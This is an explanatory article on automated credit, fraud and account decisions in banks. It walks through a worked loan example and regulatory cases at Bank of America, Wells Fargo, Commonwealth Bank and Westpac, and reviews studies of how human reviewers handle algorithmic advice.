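# Automated decisions inside bank systems: oversight, audit and explanation

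## What is a decision API, and how does it differ from AI that advises?

Automated decision-making in banking is the use of software to make decisions about customers, such as whether to approve a loan, let a payment through, or allow continued use of an account. Lenders have ranked applicants with statistical scores since the 1950s, but for much of that time the score was part of a file that a loan officer read before signing. Now, one computer system often requests a decision from another, receives it within a second or two, and carries it out without anyone reading the file.

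The two systems communicate through a decision API. (An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and receives a reply.) A decision API receives a customer's data and returns a decision, which the calling system then carries out. A decision engine produces the decision, using software that combines data look-ups, the bank's policy rules, one or more predictive models and cut-offs. An embedded decision takes effect this way, through the bank's systems and without a person having to act. Advisory AI gives its output to a person, who then makes the decision. The same model can serve either purpose, so the difference is easiest to see by putting one loan application through both.

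### One application, step by step

Helen Marsh, an imaginary customer of an imaginary bank, applies on her phone for a personal loan of 9,000 over four years. (Pounds, dollars or euros: nothing here turns on it.) She taps "submit", and the bank's loan system sends this request to the decision API:

```
POST /credit-decisions
{
  "application_id": "A-20417",
  "product": "personal_loan",
  "amount": 9000,
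  "term_months": 48,
  "date_of_birth": "1991-03-14",
  "annual_income": 31000,
  "months_in_job": 7
}
```

The engine first fetches the data missing from the request. It gets Marsh's report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and repayment and sells them to lenders. The report shows two credit cards with a combined limit of 5,000 and 4,650 owed, no missed payments, and three credit applications in the past six weeks.

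The engine then applies the eligibility rules, which are yes-or-no tests that someone at the bank wrote down: the applicant is at least 18, has had no bankruptcy in the past six years, and would spend less than 40% of her income on debt repayments. Marsh passes them all. If she had failed one, the engine would have returned a refusal without running the model. Some refusals that customers attribute to an AI therefore come from a single rule in a table, which a credit committee may have agreed on years ago.

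Then the engine runs the model, a formula fitted by computer to the records of past borrowers that turns facts about an applicant into a prediction. These facts are the model's input variables, or features. Marsh's include the share of her card limits in use (93%), her months in the job (7) and her recent credit applications (3). The output is a default probability, the estimated chance that she will fail to repay, which this bank defines as falling three months behind within the first two years. For Marsh the model returns 0.12. If the model is accurate on average, about 12 in every 100 applicants with that prediction will default, but the output doesn't show whether Marsh will be one of them.

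Many lenders convert the probability into a score, a number on a scale that staff and customers find easier to handle. Under one common convention every 20 points double the odds of repayment. If 600 points stand for odds of 20 to 1, the conversion is:

score = 600 + (20 / ln 2) × ln(odds / 20)

Marsh's odds of repaying are 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3 to 1, which gives her 571 points. The bank's cut-off, the level at which the engine switches from one outcome to another, is a default probability of 8%, equivalent to odds of 11.5 to 1 and a score of 584. Her score is 13 points below the cut-off because her 12% default probability is above 8%.

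The last step is a comparison of two numbers. Since 0.12 is greater than 0.08, the API returns:

```
{
  "application_id": "A-20417",
  "decision": "REFUSE",
  "default_probability": 0.12,
  "cut_off": 0.08,
  "reason_codes": ["R14", "R31"],
  "model_version": "6.3",
  "policy_version": "2026-10-02"
}
```

The reason codes stand for short standard statements of the main reasons for a refusal. At this bank, R14 means "balances too high compared with card limits" and R31 means "too many recent applications for credit". The loan system receives the word "REFUSE" and closes the file. A mailing system looks up the two codes, inserts the matching sentences into a template and sends Helen Marsh the letter. Another system blocks any new application from her for 30 days. The engine stores the inputs, versions, scores and actions in a decision log. All of this happens without any bank employee knowing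 about her.

The model produced only the number 0.12. The engine turned that number into a refusal by comparing it with 0.08, and the refusal took effect because a programmer had connected the word "REFUSE" to the closing of files. The bank could send the result to a loan officer's screen instead without changing the model.

### Approve, refuse or refer

Most engines can approve an application, refuse it, or refer it to a person. Marsh's bank automatically approves applicants with a default probability below 6%, sends those between 6% and 8% to a loan officer, and refuses those above 8%. Rules can also trigger a referral, for instance when the bureau has no record of the applicant's address or when her stated income does not fit the salary payments into her account. A referred case has a human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person reviews and approves the output before it takes effect.

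The width of the referral band depends on staffing as well as risk. Suppose the bank receives 3,000 applications a day and a tenth of them fall between 6% and 8%. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each file gets through about 30 a day, so the bank needs ten officers to review them. Raising the upper limit to 13% would send Marsh's application to a person, but if a third of all applications then fell inside the band, the bank would need more than thirty officers.

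Referral differs from advisory AI in more than scale. Officers in the referral team have a real choice over the files they receive, but the engine's cut-offs determine which files those are. Marsh's 12% is above the upper limit of 8%, so her file never reaches them. A bank can truthfully say that its lending process includes human review even though nobody reviewed her application before it was refused.

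### The same model, with a loan officer reading the score

The bank could instead connect the model only to a loan officer's screen. The model would receive the same data and return the same 0.12, which the screen would show next to the 8% guideline and the two main reasons. The officer could then call Marsh and learn that she has worked at the same hospital for four years, became a permanent employee seven months ago, and made all three recent applications while looking for this one loan. He could approve the 9,000, offer her 5,000, refuse, or wait until Monday to decide.

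If he goes home without acting, Marsh has neither a loan nor a refusal yet. With the embedded decision, the refusal goes through unless somebody steps in, and nobody has a reason to because nobody knows about it. Most of the other differences follow from this one.

| | Embedded decision | Advisory AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act for it to take effect | No one | The loan officer |
| Speed | Seconds | Minutes to days |
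| Volume | Computing capacity sets the limit | Staff numbers set the limit, at about 30 files per officer a day |
| Reversibility | The bank can only correct a decision that has already taken effect | The officer can disregard the score at no cost until he signs |
| What staff can see | A closed file afterwards, perhaps with reason codes | The score, the file and the customer beforehand |
| Where bank policy sits | In rules, cut-offs, referral bands and the model | In a lending manual, the model and the officer's judgement |

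Whether a decision can be reversed is less clear-cut than the table suggests. If the bank reopens Marsh's file within the hour, she may lose nothing. After a week, she may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and the engine's credit search may still appear on her bureau record, where other lenders' models can use it as an input. Approvals are even harder to reverse, because the customer already has the money. Advisory AI avoids these problems only because time passes between the score and the officer's signature. An officer who signs within five seconds of seeing each score loses most of that advantage.

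Errors are easier to notice in the advisory arrangement because somebody looks at each case anyway, while in the embedded one the bank has to go looking for them. The loan officer also has facts that never entered the model, such as the four years at the hospital. If Marsh asks a branch employee about her embedded refusal, the employee finds only a closed file and two codes. An unusual pattern, such as a sudden run of refusals among hospital staff, does not show up in any single file. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a global survey's view that with more automated decisions "errors become harder to detect". That is a general judgement without an error count, but it is consistent with how the two arrangements work.

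There are still good reasons to embed decisions. The same version of an engine gives identical answers to two applicants with identical data, and no one can guarantee that consistency from two loan officers, or from one officer on different days. Customers also mostly want an answer straight away. And although the officer's telephone call helped Marsh, such calls can also let charm, accent and prejudice influence the decision.

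### Where the bank's policy sits

Much of the bank's policy lies in parts of the engine outside the model, and the cut-off is the clearest example.

Suppose that the bank earns 520 after costs on a loan of Marsh's size if the borrower repays, and loses 6,000 on average if she defaults. With a default probability p, the expected profit on the loan is:

(1 − p) × 520 − p × 6,000

The expected result is zero when p = 520 / (520 + 6,000), which is just under 8%. So the cut-off is the bank's break-even point, rounded. At Marsh's 12%, the expected loss is about 262.

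If the bank raises its interest rate so that a repaid loan earns 900, the break-even point rises to 900 / 6,900, or about 13%. If the cut-off rises too, Marsh gets her loan, even though her data, the model and the 0.12 haven't changed. (A real bank would also have to consider whether higher repayments might make default more likely, which would raise the 0.12.) A bank can accept thinner margins to grow, or cut back lending if it fears a recession, by editing one number in a configuration file. That edit can change the outcome for thousands of applicants overnight.

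The rules contain the same kind of policy choices. Somebody chose six years for the bankruptcy rule and 40% for the limit on repayments. The model also contains policy choices, because somebody defined default as being three months behind within two years. A different definition would have produced a different formula and might have ranked the applicants differently. When AI only advises, many of these choices still exist, but they are in a manual that the officer can read, disagree with and occasionally ignore. A decision engine applies them in the same way to every case, including cases their author never considered.

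Anyone who checks an embedded decision by testing only the model would miss faults in the cut-off and the eligibility rules. Even with a flawless model, the system will refuse the wrong people if the cut-off is badly chosen or an eligibility rule misreads a foreign address.

### Payments, freezes, limits and refunds

Credit is the familiar case, but other parts of the bank use decision APIs in much the same way. Suppose a customer sends 1,400 late at night to someone she has never paid before. Before releasing the money, the payment system calls a decision API with the amount, recipient, device and time. A fraud model returns a probability of 0.31 that the payment is fraudulent. The bank releases payments below 0.05, holds those between 0.05 and 0.25 for an analyst, and blocks the rest, much as it would approve, refer or refuse a credit application. The API therefore returns "block", and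 the payment doesn't go through.

An overnight monitoring run can freeze accounts by scoring each one for signs of money laundering and setting a "no withdrawals" flag on any that score above the cut-off. A bank might also re-score its cardholders each month and lower the credit limit to just above the current balance for anyone whose default probability has passed 10%. A refund engine might need no model, only a rule that refunds a disputed charge immediately and leaves the investigation for later if the charge is under 25 and the customer has made fewer than three claims this year. Like automatic loan approvals, this refund is an embedded decision in the customer's favour.

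These service decisions differ from Marsh's application in two ways. Marsh asked for a loan and was waiting for an answer, whereas a customer whose account the bank freezes has asked for nothing and may find out when her card fails at a supermarket till. The bank also has less time to decide. A loan applicant can wait until Monday for an officer's decision, but the bank has to release or stop an instant payment within moments, and money that has reached a fraudster is hard to get back. A bank could run its lending on advisory AI if it were willing to pay the staff, but it could not have an analyst review every card payment, so in fraud control the practical choice is mostly where to set the cut-offs and how many cases to refer.

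### How common are embedded decisions?

Surveys give only a partial answer, mainly because they count systems or firms rather than decisions. The most detailed figures for one country come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. The survey covered 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks and building societies. Of the AI uses these firms reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, and only 2% were fully autonomous.

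A semi-autonomous group falls between those two figures. These systems can make a range of decisions alone but are designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. The survey puts this group at "24% of those", which literally means 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all uses. If the phrase loosely refers to 24% of all uses, the group is nearly twice as large.

The share of customer decisions that take effect without a person could be far higher than 2%, though the survey doesn't measure how much higher. First, Marsh's bank has a referral band, so its engine would most naturally count as semi-autonomous, even though it refused her without human review. Second, the survey gives every use the same weight, so an assistant that helps five lawyers search contracts counts as much as an engine that settles a million loan applications a year. Third, the survey asked about AI, so it may not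 include engines that run on fixed rules alone, like the one in the refund example.

Gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it, accounted for 32% of the firms' AI uses, more than any other model type. It works well on tables of customer data, which credit and fraud scoring usually rely on. A third of the firms used AI to detect fraud, and another 31% expected to within three years. Retail banking made up 11% of uses. It was one of three areas, along with general insurance and risk and compliance, where firms most often rated a use as highly material, broadly meaning very important to the business.

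The two authorities published the next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, 86% of which used AI, and 105 answered the full set of questions. Those questions covered agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan steps and act through software tools. Of the 105 firms, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions (firms could evidently give more than one answer, since these shares total well over 100%). Only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

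The 2026 figures can't be compared with the 2024 figures to show a trend, because the 2% in 2024 was a share of AI uses and the 2% in 2026 is a share of firms. An engine like the one at Marsh's bank is also not an agent, because it runs the same fixed sequence for every applicant. The 2026 figures therefore show that firms are cautious about giving language models the power to act on customers' money, but not that banks hesitate to embed decisions, which many were doing long before agents existed.

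*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that firms in the 2026 edition rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems rose. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled, partly because more firms answered. Much of the growth is probably in office tools, because generative AI now makes up 56% of reported systems, and productivity and coding agents are the most widespread kinds. Software may therefore be making more high-stakes decisions even though the share of highly material systems has fallen.

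Third-party products made up 53% of the highly material systems in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier. Wraight notes that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. When a bank buys its engine, its staff may be able to change the cut-off applied to the model's output without being able to say much about the model itself.

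One such supplier, Upstart, runs a US lending marketplace where banks and credit unions pay to use its models for underwriting, identity checks and fraud detection. In its amended quarterly filing for the period to June 2026, Upstart (2026) reported that 91% of loans on the platform in the first half of the year were fully automated, compared with 92% a year earlier. The platform handled about 558,000 originations in the second quarter, or about 6,100 a day, counting each draw on a revolving credit line. If a loan officer read 30 files a day, reading them all would take about 200 officers working every day.

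Upstart defines the 91% as the share of loans made, excluding the revolving credit line, that went end to end without the company requiring any human involvement. For personal loans, "end to end" runs from the first rate request until the money is paid out. For car loans and home equity lines (revolving loans secured on the borrower's house), it stops at approval, because local requirements and outside parties can make human action necessary before funding.

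The 91% figure excludes people who did not get a loan. In the same six months, only 19.2% of genuine rate inquiries ended in a loan. The rest, roughly four in five, did not, either because the engine refused them or because the customer disliked the offer. Refusals probably involve staff even less often than approvals do, since there is no point in verifying the income of someone who will not get the money, but this is an inference that the 91% figure cannot confirm.

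The 91% figure also may not apply to other kinds of lending. On its *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Upstart said that more than a quarter of its home loans were fully automated, with an average of six days from application to signing. Unsecured lending, the kind Marsh applied for, brought in about 94% of Upstart's fee revenue in the second quarter. The 91% therefore describes one highly automated company whose main business is the type of loan easiest to automate, and a bank with a large mortgage book could automate a very different share of its loans.

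## What happens when an embedded decision is wrong?

A loan officer who misreads a payslip wrongly refuses one applicant. A decision engine that misreads the same kind of payslip refuses everyone who submits one, until somebody finds out. Three quantities determine how many people that is:

people affected = decisions per day × share wrongly decided × days until the bank stops it

Suppose an engine makes 10,000 decisions a day and wrongly refuses 1% of applicants, and the bank takes 90 days to discover the fault. The engine would wrongly refuse 100 people a day and 9,000 in all (slightly fewer if some apply twice). The total would be 700 if the bank found the fault within a week, and 146,000 if it took four years.

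Time to discovery is usually easier to reduce than volume or error rate, because banks want high volume and a 1% error rate is already low. It also varies widely. The faults described below lasted from eight months to more than six years.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020, 12 US states paid unemployment benefits through prepaid debit cards run by Bank of America. The pandemic put millions of people out of work, and that summer the bank received a surge of reports from cardholders that someone else had taken their money. US law requires a bank to investigate such reports in good faith. Until late September, staff investigating a report might compare the place of the withdrawal with the cardholder's home, look at cash machine footage or contact the cardholder. These details come from the *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement between the bank and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau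 (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

On 28 September 2020 Bank of America began running cardholders' fraud reports through an automated filter with three indicators. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* described the filter as "a simple set of flags". If a report met any of the indicators, the software rejected the claim and the bank froze the card account with no further investigation. A frozen account could not pay out benefits or receive new ones, so a cardholder who reported $200 stolen could lose access to her whole income.

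The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, before the launch that some of the filter's results would be wrong. In an internal presentation from that September, the bank acknowledged that finding real fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

Complaints might have forced the bank to act sooner, but customers could hardly get through. They could report a disputed payment only by telephone, and between September and December 2020 they waited an average of over an hour to reach the team that took those reports. In California, the denial letters didn't mention the freeze. The bank also generally sent Californians to the state's employment department to prove their identity again, but hadn't told the department about the filter. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it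 was answering and resolving 1% of its calls. Until March 2021 the only alternative was a hardship complaint that reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

The bank also ran the filter over more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. Separately, from 4 October to 2 December 2020, the filter kept flagging accounts but the freezes did not take effect. When the bank discovered this, it froze most of those accounts on or about 17 December.

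From 18 March 2021 the bank used a milder block, which customers could lift by verifying their identity with the bank itself. It stopped relying on the filter alone on 8 June. By then the filter had rejected about 188,000 claims, roughly 740 a day, from people whom the CFPB classed as wrongly denied. The CFPB allowed for the possibility that states would later disqualify some of them from benefits. Cardholders went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car.

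On its page *Bank of America, N.A* (2022), the CFPB put the harm at hundreds of millions of dollars but didn't set a total for repayment. The bank had to refund the disputed payments it had wrongly refused to cover, add a lump sum for the consequences of the freeze, and let customers claim more through an individual review. It also paid a $100 million penalty to the CFPB and $125 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks (OCC, 2022).

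Only part of this settlement has formally ended. *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (regreport.info, 2026) reports that the OCC terminated its order in June 2026, and *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) confirms that this was the order about the benefit cards. The termination doesn't necessarily mean the bank met every requirement, because the OCC also ends orders when the unmet parts have become outdated or when it moves them into a new order (OCC, 2026). The CFPB's page on its own order showed no termination as of June 2026.

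### Wells Fargo's loan modifications and account freezes

Borrowers who fall behind on a mortgage can sometimes get a loan modification, a change of terms that makes the repayments affordable and lets them keep the house. From at least 2011 until April 2018, Wells Fargo assessed requests with formulas that overstated attorneys' fees. As a result, according to the CFPB's Wells Fargo *Consent Order* (2022), the bank sometimes offered no modification to people who qualified for one.

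Suppose a lender offers a loan modification only if the new repayment would be at most 1,000 a month, and a borrower's would be 990. If the tool adds 3,000 of fees that nobody will charge, spread over 20 years, the repayment rises by 12.50 a month before interest, to 1,002.50, and the tool refuses the modification. A borrower whose repayment came to 700 would still pass. The formula would give the right answer in most cases, so anyone who checked a handful of files could easily conclude that it worked.

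Wells Fargo learned of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it did not hurt anyone's chance of a modification. The bank tried to correct the fee calculation anyway, but did not discover until March 2018 that the correction had failed, so the error continued for more than four years after the bank knew about it. The CFPB did not say whether an employee signed off on each refusal, but an employee who saw only the tool's result would have had little reason to question the fee used to calculate it.

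The first public estimate of the damage was also too low. In 2018 the bank admitted to failing hundreds of borrowers, according to Nolo's *Wells Fargo Must Compensate Consumers for Illegal Foreclosures*. By the 2022 order, the figure had risen to about 3,200 mortgage accounts, some of which had ended in wrongful foreclosure. The bank was paying the affected borrowers about $77.2 million, an average of $24,000 per account. A separate error from 2013 to 2018 recorded about 190 living borrowers as dead, so the bank never assessed them for a type of loan modification that required no application. They received about $2.4 million in total.

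From at least 2011 to October 2016, when Wells Fargo suspected that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts too. More than a million customers lost access to their money, for at least two weeks on average. The bank was repaying them over $160 million, or about $160 each.

In its press release, the CFPB blamed the freezes on "a faulty automated filter's determination". Its order is more careful, saying that the bank relied "largely" on a fraud detection system that picked out accounts "for employee review". An employee was therefore supposed to review a flagged account before it was frozen, but the CFPB didn't report how much that employee checked. The case is relevant here mainly because the bank froze all of a customer's accounts when it could have held only the suspect deposit, as it later began doing where that was enough to prevent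 fraud. A better fraud model would have flagged fewer innocent customers, but those it still flagged would have lost access to every account.

Under the CFPB's order, Wells Fargo agreed to more than $2 billion in redress and a $1.7 billion penalty, but those totals cover much else, especially car loans (CFPB, *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A*, 2022). Wells Fargo (2025) announced the order's termination on 28 January 2025.

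### Commonwealth Bank's missing rent

In July 2011, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an automated system for assessing personal overdraft applications. The system included a calculator that worked out whether the customer could afford to repay. Because of a programming error, the calculator ignored the housing and living expenses that some customers had declared, entering zero for housing and a benchmark for living costs that was sometimes much lower than the customer's own figure.

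Take an applicant with 3,000 a month after tax, 1,400 in rent and 1,700 in other expenses, who is 100 short every month. With no rent and a benchmark of 1,100, the calculator would show 1,900 to spare and the bank would approve the overdraft. Some of the real cases were like this. The bank approved people whose declared expenses exceeded their declared income, according to ASIC's *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016). (ASIC is the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates consumer lending.)

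The fault in the calculator lasted until September 2015. By then the bank had approved 9,577 customers it would otherwise have declined, and given another 1,152 a higher limit than it should have. An executive told a public inquiry in 2018 that several of the bank's controls should have caught such an error but did not. The bank fixed the fault 17 days after discovering it, Australian Associated Press reported in *CBA took 4 years to discover program error*. The calculator had been wrong for about 1,500 days by the time it was fixed, so even an instant repair would have reduced the number of people affected by only about 1%.

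This fault gave customers the overdrafts they had asked for, and people rarely complain about an approval. The harm came later, when some could not repay, and by then it would have looked like ordinary bad debt. The overdraft business was also growing fast, from 120,000 customers in 2011 to 550,000 three years later, according to The New Daily's *Royal Commission* (2018). Commonwealth Bank (2016) put the customers affected at under 2% of its overdraft customers, few enough to go unnoticed in that growth.

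The bank wrote off about A$2.5 million in balances, an average of A$233 per customer, and paid A$180,000 in penalties, which was not an admission of guilt. The bank presented the error as one it had found and reported itself. ASIC credited the bank with reporting the breach, but added that the report followed ASIC's own surveillance.

### Westpac's benchmark

Another Australian bank, Westpac, also used a benchmark for living costs in its automated lending system, but deliberately. The benchmark, the Household Expenditure Measure, estimates what households spend. Between December 2011 and March 2015, the system approved 261,987 home loans (Lavan, *Landmark victory for Westpac*). Australian law required lenders to assess whether a loan would be unsuitable for the borrower, and ASIC sued, alleging that the system ignored the expenses applicants declared (ASIC, 2019).

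ASIC also objected to how Westpac assessed loans on which the borrower pays only interest for the first few years. The system calculated the repayments as if the borrower would pay off the principal over the whole life of the loan. On a hypothetical loan of 300,000 at 6% over 30 years, that gives about 1,799 a month. But if the first five years are interest-only, the borrower has to repay the principal over the remaining 25 years, at about 1,933 a month.

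Justice Perram dismissed both claims in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation (Liability Trial)* (2019). The Act required lenders to make an assessment but did not specify how. A lender "may do what it wants in the assessment process", he wrote, but "what it cannot do is make unsuitable loans" (quoted in *Responsible lending reset*). The Federal Court dismissed ASIC's appeal in June 2020, in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2020). Westpac repaid nobody, and the case produced no count of people harmed. Even so, Westpac and other lenders have since changed their assessment procedures, according to Bright Law's *Responsible lending case note*.

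The two Australian cases show that an automated step can be wrong by different standards. Commonwealth Bank's calculator departed from the bank's own policy, so the bank could work out the correct answers and count the differences. Westpac's system worked as designed, so looking for coding errors could not settle whether the design was good for borrowers. The Westpac judgment also makes it less certain that a court would have penalised Commonwealth Bank just for using a benchmark. Approving people who already spent more than they earned would have been much harder to defend, since the law still forbade unsuitable loans.

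### The 2026 penalties for missed alerts

In the most prominent recent case, the software flagged too little. On 13 October 2026 the OCC fined Bank of America $750 million, its largest penalty ever, over failures in the bank's controls against money laundering. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the bank's monitoring system had failed to properly check trillions of dollars in transactions, which led to many late reports on suspicious activity. The U.S. Treasury put the combined penalties at more than $1.21 billion.

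The OCC found problems well beyond software, including poorly trained staff and an audit team that missed long-standing problems, and the case did not involve a wrong decision about a particular customer. It resembles the overdraft case in one respect, because a money launderer whose payment goes through has no reason to call the bank. It also resembles the Wells Fargo case, because the OCC found that the bank had known for years that it was failing to pass suspicious activity to investigators. More than a year after agreeing to a 2024 order to improve its controls, it was still failing to do so.

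### One fault, repeated

People would make mistakes at these volumes too. A bank would need about 333 loan officers to read 10,000 files a day if each officer read 30. If each officer wrongly refused 1% of applicants, there would again be 9,000 wrong refusals after 90 days. But different people would be refused, and they would have different ways to respond.

Suppose loan officers each wrongly refuse 1% of applicants. If their errors are independent, the errors are spread across all sorts of applicants, and a second opinion helps because the chance that two officers both wrongly refuse the same person is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. A faulty decision engine gives the same wrong answer to the same data however often the customer applies. If it can't read payslips from one large hospital group, whose staff make up 1% of applicants, the overall error rate is still 1%, but for the hospital's staff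 it is 100%. The bank has in effect stopped lending to them without anyone deciding to.

A wrongly refused applicant may not do better at another bank, because many banks buy their systems from outside suppliers. If two banks use the same system with the same fault, both can refuse the applicant, and the refusals will look like independent judgements. If the second bank can see the first refusal, it may even treat it as support for its own.

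Errors by individual loan officers are easier to spot in one way, because officers make different decisions. A manager who sees that one officer refuses twice as many nurses as the others will ask why. An automated system treats identical applications the same way, so managers have no such differences to notice and can mistake its consistency for accuracy. A rise in the refusal rate from 40% to 41% could as easily come from a new advertising campaign as from an error in the system. A bank therefore needs deliberate ways to monitor the system and stop it.

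This contrast has limits, because officers who work from the same bad manual or share the same prejudice will also repeat the same mistake. A shared fault is also far easier to correct once someone has found it. Commonwealth Bank could change one calculator and then count exactly how many customers it had wrongly approved. No bank could produce such a count for the mistakes that 333 loan officers made on bad days. A bank can do this for an engine only if it has kept usable decision logs and diagnoses the fault correctly, which took Wells Fargo two attempts.

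### Rules, calculators and machine learning

These were mostly failures of rules and calculators. Bank of America's filter rejected claims that met one of three indicators. Wells Fargo's modification error was in a formula, Commonwealth Bank's was in a programmed calculator, and the Westpac dispute was about a benchmark. The possible exception is Wells Fargo's fraud detection system, which may have included a statistical model, but the CFPB didn't describe how it worked. None of the cases is evidence that machine learning makes worse decisions than the methods it replaces.

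Much of what went wrong could still happen to an engine with a machine-learning model inside. The number of wrong decisions would still depend on how many decisions the engine makes and how long the fault lasts. An excessive response, such as freezing every account over one deposit, would do the same damage, and so would an appeal route that cannot handle the number of appeals. A model is also just as vulnerable to a wrongly inserted zero. If a data feed failed and the engine recorded Helen Marsh as using 0% of her card limits instead of 93%, the model would still return a default probability, probably a much lower one, and the bank might lend her the 9,000 with no sign of an error.

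A fault is harder to identify in a model's prediction than it was in the rent field. Once somebody looked in the right place, the zero was plainly an error, and the bank could rerun the cases with the correct rent. The bank has no correct figure to compare with a model's 12%. Marsh may be one of the 88 in 100 who would have repaid, but refusing her would still not show that the model was faulty. The bank can only judge the model by comparing its predictions with whether large numbers of borrowers repaid.

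That comparison can take a long time. Marsh's bank counts a default if it happens within two years, so the full results for a new model version arrive two years after its first loans. An engine that made 100 wrong approvals a day would have made 73,000 by then, although a bank that watched for early missed payments would probably notice the problem sooner. The bank never gets that evidence for applicants the engine wrongly refuses, because the bank never lent to them.

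## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The obvious safeguard against a faulty engine is a person who checks its decisions before they take effect. That person has to override the engine's wrong decisions (replace them with different ones) without overriding its correct ones. Accepting correct decisions matters more than it may seem, because a decent engine is right most of the time.

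Suppose an engine makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 100 of them wrong. A team of reviewers catches 80 of the 100 mistakes, which would be impressive, but also overrides 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions. The team fixes 80 decisions and spoils 198. With the same catch rate, it would have to wrongly override fewer than about 0.8% of the correct decisions to do more good than harm. (This sum treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly freezing an account does ten times the damage of wrongly leaving one open, reviewers could release a good many accounts by mistake and still be worth having.)

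### Bank staff with a biased adviser

The largest experiment with bank staff comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and the rest from human resources.

The researchers had 528 members of the public play borrowers in a game. Each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and could pay back as much of it as they liked. The researchers used the results to train two models to predict who would repay well. The "generic" model took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" model used neither. Each banker then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to, with advice from one of the models or with no advice. Bankers' pay depended on how much one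 of their chosen borrowers paid back. The human resources staff did the same with job applicants, whose task was to add up numbers.

The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both models equally often, but neither very often. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

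| Average repayment per 100 units lent | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers' own choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| If they had always followed the AI | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Choosing borrowers at random would have brought in about 108, so the bankers' judgement added almost nothing, with or without advice. The table probably overstates the models' performance, though, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same 528 people.

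Despite all these overrides, the generic model still pulled choices towards men and Germans across both professions. Participants also had preferences of their own, and those with the fair model kept acting on them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues concluded in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

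An older experiment suggests one reason people might override an algorithm in the wrong cases. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to predict risk in loan applications and in the release of defendants before trial. They varied how the workers saw the algorithm's prediction. Almost every version made the workers' predictions more accurate than they were without the algorithm. But the workers could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's in any version, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. They also showed bias in how they used it.

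The participants were laypeople, so the experiment is weak evidence of how trained loan officers behave. But the European professionals seem to have had a similar blind spot. How much they said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they had followed it.

### Why review turns into routine approval

The more familiar worry about human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should prompt doubt. The European experiment found little sign of it, but the set-up gave it little chance to develop. Participants made only 12 choices, had no backlog, and could pick either applicant with equal ease. In a bank's review queue, the engine's answer is usually already filled in, the next file is waiting, and an override may require a written reason.

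Rare errors make the problem worse. If one decision in 100 is wrong and a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer reads for about 17 hours, or almost two and a half working days, for each mistake there is to find. If the bank improves the engine so that one in 1,000 is wrong, she reads for nearly five weeks. Her attention will probably drift. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* formally models how people work with AI. In the model, people have less reason to make an effort as the AI gets better, so a high-performing algorithm can produce worse combined results than a weaker one that keeps its users alert.

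Agreeing with the engine is also safer for the reviewer personally. Suppose a loan officer receives Helen Marsh's application with a recommendation to refuse it. He learns about her four years at the hospital and puts her chance of default at 5%, not 12%. At 5%, the bank can expect to earn 194 on the loan (0.95 × 520 − 0.05 × 6,000, using the earlier figures). But if he approves it and she defaults, the file will show that he overruled the engine. If she repays, he gets no credit. If he refuses, nobody will find out that she would have repaid. Unless his bank counts good overrides as well as bad ones, he does better by agreeing, even when he is fairly sure the engine is wrong.

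(Incentives can also push the other way. An officer with a monthly target for approvals has a reason to override refusals, whether or not the applicants deserve it.)

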